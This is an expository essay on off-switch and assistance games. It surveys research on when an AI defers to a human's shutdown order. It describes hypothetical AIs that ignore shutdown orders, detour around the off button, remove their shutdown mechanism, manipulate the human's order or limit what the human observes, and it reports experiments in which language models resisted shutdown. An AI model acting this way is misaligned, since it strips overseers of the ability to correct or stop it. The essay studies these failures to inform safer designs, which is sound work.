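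A referee suggested to Neth that people should not build AIs that follow unusual decision rules if those rules create significant risks. Neth replies that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want an AI to reflect that. Benavoli and colleagues, who also wrote *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, answer that an AI can reflect these attitudes without giving up ordinary Bayesian learning. It can have precise probabilities about a person whose preferences are imprecise or who does not maximize expected utility. This answers Neth's point if the AI learns and decides in the standard way on that person's behalf, but not if it copies her way of making decisions.

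### An AI that doubts its own updating

Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize, but doesn't require it to actually do so. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that always updates correctly but thinks it might fail to.

Neth argues that no agent should be certain that it will conditionalize, because this depends on physical processes that can fail. A person might have a stroke, and an AI's hardware or software might develop a fault. A sufficiently advanced AI would plausibly realize this about itself.

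Suppose the bettor at the races thinks there is a probability q that they will update backwards on the forecast and back the wrong horse. Backing the wrong horse is worth 1/4 − 6/4 = −1.25, so listening to the forecast is worth 0.25(1 − q) − 1.25q, or 0.25 − 1.5q. This is negative if q is above 1/6. The bettor should then refuse the forecast, even though it is free, accurate and relevant, and even if they would in fact have updated correctly.

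The hotel AI has less to gain from listening, so less self-doubt is enough to make it refuse to listen. Suppose the range is −10 to 90, the user never errs, and the AI mistakes "yes" for "no", or "no" for "yes", with probability q. Listening is then worth 40.5 − 41q, and booking at once is better if q is above about 1.2 percent. The break-even rate for the user's own errors is the same. The table below compares a 2 percent chance of each kind of mistake.

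| Source of mistakes | Book at once | Listen, then choose | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| The user answers wrongly 2% of the time | 40 | 40 | 39.7 |
| The AI updates backwards 2% of the time | 40 | 39.7 | 40.5 |

The last row assumes that something outside the AI carries out the answer, so deferring does not depend on what the AI believes afterwards. The proof of the first theorem never uses those beliefs. If the AI trusts the user but doubts itself, it has a reason to want a switch that works automatically. In a footnote, Neth also distinguishes between an answer that takes effect automatically and one that the AI hears before deciding what to do. In the first case, misleading answers can give the AI a reason not to defer. In the second, the AI may refuse because it expects the information to do harm.

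Real off switches differ in how much they depend on the AI. A command that ends an AI agent's process works whatever the agent believes, but typing "stop" into a chat works only if the agent interprets it correctly and acts on it.

A failure to update makes listening harmful only if it leads the AI to a worse choice than it would have made without the information. If the AI sometimes missed the answer and kept its earlier beliefs, it would book the hotel in those cases, just as it would have done without asking, so listening would still be worth at least 40.

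### Why exact updating is out of reach

An AI also has reason to doubt itself because conditionalizing can be hard to compute. Suppose its model of the world has 100 yes-or-no variables. These have 2^100 (about 10^30) possible combinations, and conditionalizing by brute force means adding up the probabilities of all those that fit the evidence. A Bayesian network, which records which variables depend directly on which others, often makes this much easier. But Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. Later work that Neth cites showed that even approximating the answer is NP-hard, and that with continuous variables, no algorithm can do the exact calculation in every case.

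An AI with a complex model will therefore have to approximate. Neth argues that approximating does not preserve the guarantee, because any chance of failing to conditionalize, however small, makes it rational to refuse information in some situation. In the hotel example, an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of updating backwards stops listening once it is about 97 percent sure that the user would like the hotel. With a one-in-a-million chance, it stops at about 99.9 percent.

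By its own estimate, though, the AI gives up very little in these cases. It refuses to listen only if min(G, L) is less than q(G + L). At the 97 percent threshold, it forgoes about 0.05 on a booking worth almost 47. If its beliefs are accurate, the user loses almost nothing on any one decision from self-doubt of this size. But the loss grows with the stakes, and the estimate is unreliable if the AI is overconfident.

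Benavoli and colleagues reply to Neth with their simulation, in which rough approximations to Bayesian updating led to much the same decisions as more careful ones. They conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty. The simulation is good evidence that approximation need not make an AI's decisions much worse in a small problem, but it did not include AIs that doubt their own updating, so it does not answer Neth's argument about certainty. Benavoli and colleagues accept that part of his criticism remains open, including how an AI should keep updating when its description of the world may have to change, and whether it might decide not to update at all.

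### A dilemma for provable safety

Neth concludes that strong assumptions, such as those behind the first theorem, make it possible to give interesting proofs that an AI will defer or be beneficial in some other way, but many real AIs may not satisfy them. Weak assumptions cover more AIs, but little can be proved from them. He allows that some set of assumptions in between might cover real AIs and still support interesting proofs, but thinks people know too little about future AIs to say whether one exists.

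The break-even formulas suggest a partial solution. For an AI that maximizes expected utility, deferring beats the alternatives whenever ε is below the break-even rate. This result applies to imperfect humans as well as perfect ones, and the case for deferring weakens gradually as the human becomes less reliable. A similar condition on q applies to an AI that listens to a reliable human but doubts its own updating.

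However, using either condition requires knowing what the AI believes. An engineer can estimate how often people misjudge proposals, but the break-even rate depends on the AI's prior. A conditional guarantee is still useful because it identifies what to measure, but it is not a proof that applies to an AI whose beliefs nobody has inspected.

Neth argues that anyone who expects failures to be rare would have to show that AIs are very likely to meet the strong assumptions. But his examples do not show that failures would be common. How common they are depends on how often an AI is confident enough for a small error rate to matter, and useful AIs tend to become confident.

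### Preferences that cannot rank everything

Neth shows how an AI that departs from the standard theory can fail to defer, but Benavoli and colleagues argue that safety requires some departures. One concerns completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options or call them equally good.

Suppose a user choosing a hotel cares about both comfort and price. One hotel scores 8 for comfort and 2 for price, and another scores 3 and 7. If she gives comfort a weight of 45 percent, the totals are 4.7 and 5.2, and she picks the second hotel. At 55 percent they are 5.3 and 4.8, and she picks the first. If she has no fixed weight but has to choose anyway, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI that assumes a single utility function will mistake this rational user for someone who errs at random. If the AI is also certain of her preferences,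 it has a reason not to defer to her.

Their remedy is to let her say that she cannot compare the two hotels, and to have the AI learn several utility functions instead of one. If she is rational, the AI can then do no better than defer, as in their signalling game. Developers commonly align language models using data from people who had to choose between two answers, and Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure flawed from the start. This criticism goes further than their proof, which shows that deference always fails only when the AI has no uncertainty. When the AI is uncertain, forced choices make the human look less reliable, which may or may not stop it deferring.

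### An order that outranks every task

The other departure is in how much an order to shut down should count. In the shutdown game, the AI must neither block nor cause a shutdown against the human's wishes. Her preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about tasks, so the AI can add a score for shutting down or staying on to a score for the task.

Suppose task scores differ by at most 10. For the AI to obey every order to shut down, shutting down must score over 10 more than staying on, but for it never to shut down without an order, staying on must score over 10 more than shutting down. Fixed scores can't meet both conditions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the scores must depend on what the human ordered, which amounts to giving the AI a bonus for complying.

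A bonus of 11 is enough for one task. If the AI could complete five tasks by staying on, it might gain 50 by disobeying, so the bonus would have to be more than 50. No finite bonus is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so the AI could no longer tell a good task from a poor one.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the single score with two, one of which has strict priority. The AI first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's order, and considers the task's value only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. In the 100-round game, an AI with these preferences would obey the order to shut down even though staying on was worth 99 units, and however sure it was that the human had made a mistake.

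The proof shows that such preferences meet the conditions of the game, but the claim that safety requires them is too strong. A large finite bonus would be enough if the total value of the AI's tasks had a limit. The proof also doesn't show how an AI would acquire these preferences. If the training data did not record what the human had ordered, the AI would learn to favour whichever option people preferred more often, shutting down or staying on. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the priority in and letting the AI learn only about tasks, but leave the implementation to future work.

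Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the human makes no mistakes about the shutdown order, because they consider it simple enough to understand. An AI that strictly follows the order would stop the self-driving car even when the toddler gives it. This is acceptable if the car can always stop safely, and they say that the surrounding systems must be able to handle the shutdown, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

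The game also does not include any influence the AI might have over the human's order, because the order is already fixed when the AI chooses. An AI that shuts down when ordered to and one that keeps working when not ordered to shut down both comply fully, so they tie on the first score. If an AI could influence which order it received, the value of its tasks would break the tie, and it might try to keep the human from wanting to shut it down. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an AI might give something up now so that it can manipulate the button later.

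An AI that also put the probability of obeying future orders first might refuse to enter a tunnel with poor reception, because no errand could make up for even a tiny chance of missing an order. Benavoli and colleagues note a similar problem with an AI that puts "do not kill" above everything else. It might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

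### Do language models resemble these agents?

Neth grants for the sake of argument that an AI follows some decision rule. Whether a trained language model does is an empirical question. One could ask a model how likely a user is to enjoy a hotel if she refuses it, then tell it that she refused and ask again. If the two answers differ, the model has not conditionalized. One could also check whether its choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single ranking. A model that failed these tests badly would have no stable G or L, and the theorems would not predict whether it defers.

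The usual training method also does not obviously produce the uncertainty that the off-switch game relies on. As Benavoli and colleagues describe, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will choose, and developers use its predictions to adjust the language model. If the reward model has no measure of uncertainty, it resembles the method in their simulation under which the AI never deferred. But a language model trained this way may not choose its actions by maximizing the predicted reward, so the result does not carry over directly.

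The 2025 shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. An AI that put shutdown orders above every task would comply in both cases. An AI that treated the instruction as evidence of what people want should, if anything, give it more weight in the system prompt. The result fits neither description well, and suggests that the models' willingness to shut down depended partly on details of presentation that play no role in the off-switch game.

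## An AI whose model of the human is wrong

An AI can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become certain of something false. Unlike the AIs in the last section, which doubted their own updating or followed unusual decision rules, the AIs in this section update correctly but start from a wrong model. The mistake is in either the set of values the AI considers possible for U or its assumption about how the human's answers depend on U. Such a model is misspecified if no amount of evidence would lead the AI to correct it.

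Suppose the hotel AI believes that U lies between 10 and 90. Then G = 50 and L = 0. With a user who never errs, booking and deferring are both worth 50, so Δ is 0, as it is for an AI that is certain of U. A query cost of 0.01, or one mistaken refusal in a million, is enough to make the AI book without asking. The hotel's real value doesn't affect this choice. If it is −80, the user loses 80 units because the AI avoided a query cost of 0.01.

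A refusal would not change the AI's beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the AI assumes the user errs 1 percent of the time, it would attribute even ten refusals in a row to error, although it would put the chance of ten independent errors at one in 10^20.

An AI that initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the hotel was bad would correct its mistake. With the same error rate, each refusal multiplies the odds of "bad" by 99, so the AI thinks "good" and "bad" are about equally likely after three refusals and is 99 percent sure of "bad" after four. A designer who narrows the range to simplify the calculation might not expect the difference between one in a million and zero to matter this much.

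A wrong model of how the human answers can have the same effect. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagines an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI decides that she is reluctant to admit liking something so plain. If its model predicts that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate as often as chocolate lovers do, it learns nothing about her preference from the request, whatever probability it initially gave to chocolate.

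### Following orders or inferring preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game. In each round, the human orders one of several actions, and the AI then carries out the order or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's comfort and price, and only the human knows the weights. She is noisily rational, and the AI uses her orders to infer the weights.

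If the AI's model of the human is correct, acting on its estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average as following every order. This is because carrying out the order is always one of the AI's options, and the AI picks the option with the highest expected value given all her orders, including the latest. For example, if a user has chosen a quiet hotel on twenty trips and then orders one above a nightclub, she may well have selected it by mistake.

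Milli and colleagues also prove that following every order is the best policy only if the human never errs. Otherwise the AI gains by sometimes disobeying. As it learns the weights, it loses its doubt, as described in "More than one round", and follows her orders only when they are the best available. In the long run, the AI can improve more on the orders of a less rational human, but those orders are noisier evidence, so it takes longer to learn from them.

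The conclusion that pure obedience has a drawback assumes that the AI's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues drop this assumption in the second half of the paper.

### Missing and superfluous features

In the simulations, the human chose among ten actions with ten features, and the AI's model contained either too few features or too many. The AI used the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the single set of weights that makes the human's orders so far most probable.

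When the AI's model had superfluous features, the AI obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than an AI that followed every order. When the model was missing features, the AI obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order.

An AI can cause harm when its model of a person's preferences leaves out a relevant feature. Suppose a user repeatedly tells an AI to book the less comfortable of two hotels because it is close to the hospital where her mother is a patient. The AI considers only comfort, so it infers that she dislikes comfort. On her next trip, both hotels are close to the hospital, and she asks for the more comfortable one. The AI treats her request as a mistake and books the less comfortable hotel.

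Some orders are not the best choice under any set of weights. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, each scored on two features: (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action is never the single best, because one of the outer two beats it or all three tie. If the features are comfort and quiet, and the user orders the middling hotel because her friends are staying there, the AI overrules her every time.

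Unnecessary features give the AI more ways to explain a strange order, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This is good advice, but it helps only if the features include the one that matters, and the designer may not have thought of it.

The AI can also misjudge how noisy the human is. An AI that uses the maximum likelihood estimate still takes the same actions, because assuming twice the true noise, for example, doubles the weights it infers and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The theoretically best AI, which averages over all possible weights, is more sensitive to this error because the noise it assumes also determines how far the human's orders outweigh its prior.

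### A test for a wrong model

An AI that uses the maximum likelihood estimate will follow the first order it receives if some set of weights makes that order the best one. The proof assumes a limit on the size of the weights. No other AI that infers preferences from orders is more obedient to a first order. If an AI using this estimate often finds that it would reject a first order, its model is probably missing something.

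Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. For a fixed number of rounds, the AI obeys the human and works out, for each order, whether it would have followed that order had it seen no others. If it almost always would have, it starts to act on its own estimates. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-round trial period, the test improved the AI's results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

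An AI that suits this test is a poor fit for the off-switch game. It keeps only one set of weights, so it has no doubt about U, and an AI with this kind of estimate never deferred in the simulation by Benavoli and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because, in the game studied by Milli and colleagues, the AI receives the order before it chooses, and the order carries no penalty. A designer who chose the estimate for its obedience could end up with an AI that readily follows a first order but never asks for one.

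### A sign error

Carey takes the game from Milli and colleagues and lets the AI's reward function contain a programming mistake. The AI can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky job is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

The AI has this function with probability 90 percent. With probability 10 percent, its function is 2 + 52θ because someone wrote a plus instead of a minus, and it doesn't know that its function might be wrong. The faulty AI values the risky job at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky job whatever the human orders.

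The AI updates correctly throughout. According to its own function, no sensible person would prefer the safe job, so it treats an order for that job as one of her rare mistakes. Telling the AI the true value of θ would not help, because it rates the other job highest when that job does the most harm.

In half of the faulty cases, or 5 percent of all cases, the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. If she plays perfectly, the other cases contribute 1.45, so the total is −1.05.

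Adding an off switch does not help by itself. Suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, once the AI has started the risky job. The faulty AI compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, so the expected value is still −1.05.

Carey then hard-wires the response, so that the AI shuts down on command whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe job and shut the AI down if it heads for the risky one. A working AI yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. She can do better by allowing the risky job when she knows it is worth 2, which brings the expected value to 1.45. The hard-wired response therefore adds 2.5 to the expected value, exactly the loss the faulty AI would otherwise have caused.

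### Going around the button

In Carey's next game, the human can order a shutdown at only one point on the way to the risky job, and the AI can take a second route that skips that point. The faulty AI expects her to stop it only by mistake, because it believes the job is worth at least 2. It assumes that she gives a random order less than 1 percent of the time, so it expects to gain no more than about half a unit from the detour. It takes the detour, and if θ is 1, the human loses 50.

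One fix is to reward the AI for shutting down. In Carey's published version the reward is 100, above the 54 that the faulty AI expects from the risky job. The faulty AI then shuts down, but so does the working AI, because 100 is more than the 1 or 2 it would otherwise get. The human places no value on a shutdown, so the game is worth 0 to her. An AI rewarded this way violates the condition that a corrigible AI must not cause its own shutdown.

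Stuart Armstrong proposed another approach, called utility indifference, in 2010. On shutting down, the AI receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it should have no reason to seek or avoid the button. Carey tries a version in which the reward equals what the AI expects once it has reached the button. If the detour around the button reduces the AI's reward by 0.01, the AI goes past the button and the human can stop it, but if the detour adds 0.01, the AI avoids the button. Carey says the second case is just as realistic, because the AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

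| Arrangement | What the faulty AI does when the risky job is harmful | What the human can obtain on average |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch that the AI may ignore | carries on | less than 0 |
| Hard-wired shutdown | shuts down | at least 0.9 |
| Hard-wired shutdown and a detour | avoids the button | less than 0 |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | shuts down, as does a working AI | 0 |
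| Hard-wired shutdown, indifference, detour costs 0.01 | shuts down | at least 0.9 |
| Hard-wired shutdown, indifference, detour earns 0.01 | avoids the button | less than 0 |

The same games can describe an AI that removes its own shutdown mechanism or builds a successor without one. In each case, a difference of 0.02 units determines whether the human can prevent a loss of 50.

A designer could try to keep adjusting the reward to match what the AI expects from avoiding the button, so that the AI is always exactly indifferent. Its choice would then often be undefined. The human could break the ties, but because the AI would be indifferent whenever it could shut down, she would end up making every such decision for it. Carey leaves this problem unsolved. He calls the version of utility indifference in his games "very naive", so the games are not evidence that every form of it must fail.

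### A mistake that passes the test

If the sign-error game ran for many rounds, the test from Milli and colleagues would probably detect the fault. When θ is 1, the human keeps ordering the safe job, but under the faulty function neither value of θ makes that job best. The AI would therefore fail the test and keep obeying.

Carey shows that a different mistake in the AI's model can defeat the test. In each round the human chooses the better of two actions, but the AI's model treats the two as one. Whenever the AI decides on this single action, it performs the worse one. The AI passes the test because its model contains only one action for her to choose, so it always predicts her choice correctly during the trial period. It then performs the worse action in every later round. If the better action is shutting down, the AI will ignore every order to shut down after the trial period.

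The example's weakness is that the AI must carry out the better action during the trial period, even though its model doesn't distinguish that action from the other. It therefore needs a way to execute orders that bypasses the model. Without one, it would do the wrong thing from the first round, whether or not anyone had tested it. Carey's main point still holds. An AI that checks its predictions inside its own model can't discover a distinction that the model lacks, so someone outside has to compare what the human ordered with what happened.

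### How much has to be right

Carey objects that the first theorem gives no protection when other safeguards have failed, because it requires the prior and the reward function to be free of critical errors. The AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and the approximations that designers must use in place of exact updating would all have to be right.

Suppose each part of a system has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a critical error. A shutdown mechanism that depends on one part then has a 99 percent chance of working, while one that depends on a hundred parts has about a 37 percent chance.

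Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small module, simple enough for people to verify rigorously. He sets three conditions, which should hold even if much of the rest of the system is wrong:

- The module can override the AI's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The AI has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The AI has some small incentive to keep it.

He thinks one could describe such a system as an assistance game, but he does not do so. Verifying the module would establish only the first condition. The other two concern the AI's incentives, which come from the unverified part of the system. In the game with the detour, for example, the hard-wired response worked as intended, but the faulty AI still avoided it.

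Gleave replies in his comment that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though he grants that some are more fragile than others. As far as he knows, the researchers who developed assistance games never claimed that their AIs would stay corrigible under errors like those Carey describes. He also prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning, for example, that things it considers 90 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time. He thinks practical systems need elements of both approaches, and that no good theory yet combines them.

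His first point is true, but it does not answer Carey's concern about how many things have to go right. The appeal to calibration has a different problem, which is that calibration is an average over many predictions. An AI could be well calibrated over 10,000 ordinary bookings and still be far too confident about ten unusual ones. Those ten would barely affect the average, but they might be the cases where its user most needs it to ask.

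### How much error preference inference tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer what someone wants from what they do. Any method for this needs a model of how people's choices depend on their preferences. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recounts, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both the preferences and the model from behaviour. A user who refuses every hotel may dislike hotels and choose well, or love hotels and choose as badly as possible. Her refusals fit both explanations, so the AI has to assume something about her or get other data.

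Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about the human do no harm. They mainly analyze what an AI concludes after unlimited data, so their analysis fits the case that matters most here, in which the AI has learned all it can and may see no reason to ask the human anything more.

An AI that assumes the human always acts optimally cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. An AI that assumes she is noisily rational can misjudge the amount of noise and still rank every course of action correctly. It can still identify the best course of action, though not necessarily rank the others, as long as she takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally.

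*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward, which is similar to what Milli and colleagues found for the maximum likelihood estimate. The shortfall in the human's apparent performance grows with the square of the mismatch in noise level, so halving the mismatch cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

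The standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor for the human or a wrong model of what her actions lead to. In 2023, Skalse and Abate required the AI to identify the best actions exactly, and presumed that a small error in the discount factor would leave it approximately right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that, however small the error in the discount factor, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a level at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

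A loan shows why this can happen. Suppose the human values a unit tomorrow at 0.9 of a unit today. She is indifferent to a deal that gives her 90 today and takes 100 from her tomorrow, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. An AI that assumes a factor of 0.95 counts the same deal as a loss of 5. If the deal is a hundred times larger, she is still indifferent, but the AI counts a loss of 500. If the AI's factor is closer to hers, the error is smaller for any given deal, but a large enough deal makes it just as big again. The AI cannot tell from her behaviour whether deals of this kind are part of what she values.

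Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that under every continuous model of the human, including the noisily rational one, two people can behave almost identically and have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on people who care very little either way. A noisily rational user approves a hotel worth 0.01β in 50.25 percent of cases and one worth −0.01β in 49.75 percent. An AI that misjudges her approval rate by half a percentage point gets the sign of U wrong, but a mistake about such a hotel hardly matters to her. This theorem is therefore less alarming for the off-switch game than the one about discounting.

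All of these are worst-case results, so they show what nobody can guarantee but give little indication of how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. *Supervised Reward Inference*, however, cites a proof by Hong and colleagues that, when actions can vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

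An AI can also be wrong about which options the human had. If she stays at the airport hotel because every other hotel is full, an AI that doesn't know this will infer that she prefers to stay near the airport. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found that such errors are catastrophic in some cases.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another common assumption, that the human's way of choosing stays fixed. A user may approve several hotels in the city centre before she discovers that she sleeps badly there. If the AI assumes that she knew her preferences from the start, it may treat her later refusals as mistakes.

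### Keeping several models

In the discussion under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one of its authors calls misspecified models of the human a severe problem and doubts that anyone could eliminate them without fully simulating human minds. The author would rather build AIs that tolerate such errors, possibly by staying uncertain between several models of the human. *Supervised Reward Inference* has the AI learn from data how behaviour relates to reward, instead of assuming the link.

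In the hotel example, adding a second model could make the AI willing to ask the user. Suppose the AI gives 95 percent probability to its range of 10 to 90 and 5 percent to a fallback range of −50 to 50. The fallback range has an expected loss of 12.5, so L rises from 0 to 0.05 × 12.5 = 0.625. The AI now asks a perfect user if asking lowers the payoff by less than 0.625. If asking didn't lower the payoff at all, the AI would also ask a user who made errors up to about 1.3 percent of the time.

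This protection weakens as the AI makes good bookings. Suppose it books five hotels, learns only that each was worth having, and treats their values as independent draws from whichever range is right. A hotel is certain to be worth having under the first range and has a one-half chance under the fallback range, so the odds on the fallback fall by a factor of 32. L drops to about 0.02, and a question that costs 0.03 is no longer worth asking. The designer could stop the AI from lowering the fallback's probability below 5 percent. That would be a form of the exaggerated doubt that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined, and if the first range is correct, the AI will keep asking questions whose answers it could have predicted.

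## A human who knows less than the AI

A human who reasons perfectly can still refuse a good proposal if the AI has seen something she hasn't. The first theorem excludes this case by assuming that she knows U. Garber and colleagues point out that the shutdown problem is most worrying for powerful AIs, which may well know a lot that people don't.

Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game keeps the AI's three options and the common payoff. Chance picks a state of the world, which determines U, and each player privately observes something about that state, but not necessarily all of it. The human is perfectly rational, which here means she approves a proposal if its average value is positive given everything she knows. Asking her doesn't reduce the payoff, there is one round, and both players know the rules. Garber and colleagues look for the best joint plan, the pair of strategies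 with the highest expected payoff.

### Deleting files

A human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

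| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human must decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. The pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

Suppose instead that the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, and the pair earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Every other joint plan earns less, so a perfectly rational human and an AI that shares her payoff do best if the AI sometimes acts without asking. Asking about modern code still helps, because the pair would earn only 1/2 if the AI decided everything alone.

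Her answers are always right about modern code and always wrong about legacy code. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and approves it on version 2.0, where it doesn't. For legacy code, G = 1.5 and L = 0.5, and r (the share of good proposals she refuses) and a (the share of bad proposals she approves) are both 1. The formula for wrong refusals and wrong approvals then gives Δ = 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.5. For modern code, Δ is 2.5. The error rates here describe how much the AI knows that she doesn't, whereas in the earlier sections they described how badly the human judged.

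### When one player knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues point out that a player with no useful information to add can do no better than leave the decision to the other. So if the human's observation already contains everything useful in the AI's, there is a best joint plan in which the AI always defers to her, and if the AI's observation contains everything useful in hers, there is one in which it never defers.

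Neither result requires anyone to know the full state. The first generalizes the original theorem, in which the AI observes nothing that the human does not. The second is less comforting, because the AI only has to know what the human knows before it can stop asking her. Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference describes an AI that reaches that point by learning over time, but an AI that starts with better information is there from the first round.

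Garber and colleagues prove that, between these extremes, giving the human more information or the AI less does not always make the AI defer more.

### A better-informed human who is asked less

In a second version of the file game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability. The code is equally likely to be type A, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on 1.1 and 2.0. Again, only the AI knows the code's type.

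| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it starts with 2, she approves. The AI does best to ask about both types, and the pair earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1. (An appendix to the paper prints 2/3 here, but the payoffs give 1.)

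Now suppose she sees the full version number. She still refuses on 1.0 but approves on 1.1, where the code is worth +0.5 on average. The AI then does best by running type A immediately and asking only about type B.

| What the human sees | AI always asks | AI runs type A at once and asks about type B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1 | 5/6 |
| Full version number | 7/6 | 4/3 |

If the AI kept asking about everything, the human's new knowledge would raise the payoff from 1 to 7/6. Letting the AI act alone on type A raises it further, to 4/3.

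Approving on version 1.1 is right for type B and wrong for type A, so better information made her answers about type A worse. The average value of asking her about type A fell from 1 to 1/3, while the average value of running type A at once is 2/3 in both cases.

Taking information away from the AI can also make it ask less. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a program but sometimes adds new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. A novice gains 2, 3 or 4 from the attempt, respectively, and an expert gains −4, −1 or 2. An AI that can tell all three levels apart asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, because then both types of programmer gain. The pair earns 11/6 on average, the maximum. If the AI can't distinguish some bugs from many, it asks only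 when there are few, and the pair's average falls to 5/3.

### Why information has this effect

A joint plan determines the states in which the action goes ahead, and new information lets the human and the AI pick out sets of states that no earlier plan could. In the three-version game, the human's knowledge of the full version number lets the pair run the code in every state except the one worth −5, but only if the AI runs type A without asking. In the bug-fixing game, the AI's extra information makes a new set of states available, but the AI has to ask more often to use it. Garber and colleagues therefore find no general rule for whether new information will make the AI defer more or less.

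Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff the pair can get from the best joint plan. This is a two-player counterpart of Good's theorem on free information. Someone who tracked only the payoff would see it improve steadily while the AI asked less and less.

The AI's questions also give the human information. In the first file game, a human who knows the AI's plan can infer from a question that the code is modern. She would learn nothing from a question if the AI asked about everything. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication that can carry one bit, and which bit is most useful can change when either player learns more.

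This accounts for only part of the effect. In both file games the human would give the same answers even if she ignored the fact that the AI had asked. The AI acts alone because it can predict where her answers will be bad, and that doesn't require her to infer anything.

### A human who draws no inference

Garber and colleagues check this with a human who decides only from her own observation and never considers why the AI asked. They think this may be the more realistic case, since experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two about each other. This human's answers and the AI's best response to them can also be computed quickly, whereas deciding whether some joint plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

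All the surprising effects of information on deference remain, and giving the human more information can now also lower the payoff. Suppose an action is worth +1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2 it is worth +2 or −3, depending on a fact that only the AI can see. The situations are equally likely, and so are the two possibilities for the AI's fact.

If the human can tell all three situations apart, she approves only in situation 1, because situation 2 averages −0.5. The AI always asks, and the pair earns 1/3. If she can recognize only situation 3, she approves in the other two, which together average +0.25. The AI then switches itself off when its fact is the bad one and asks otherwise, and the pair earns 1/2. An AI that could choose what she sees would have a reason to keep her from telling situations 1 and 2 apart. A Berkeley thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial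 Observability*, identifies three separate factors that can cause this kind of interference with a human's observations.

A human who does not consider why the AI didn't ask her also gives it a reason to ignore direct orders. Suppose that in the first file game she sees some code start running and orders the AI to stop because her computer runs version 1.0. The AI knows that the code is legacy code, so it learns from her order that the code will work and no longer doubts that it should continue. If she considered why the AI had not asked, she would realize that the code was legacy code. She would then order a stop only on version 2.0, where stopping is right, and the AI would have reason to obey.

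### Letting the players talk

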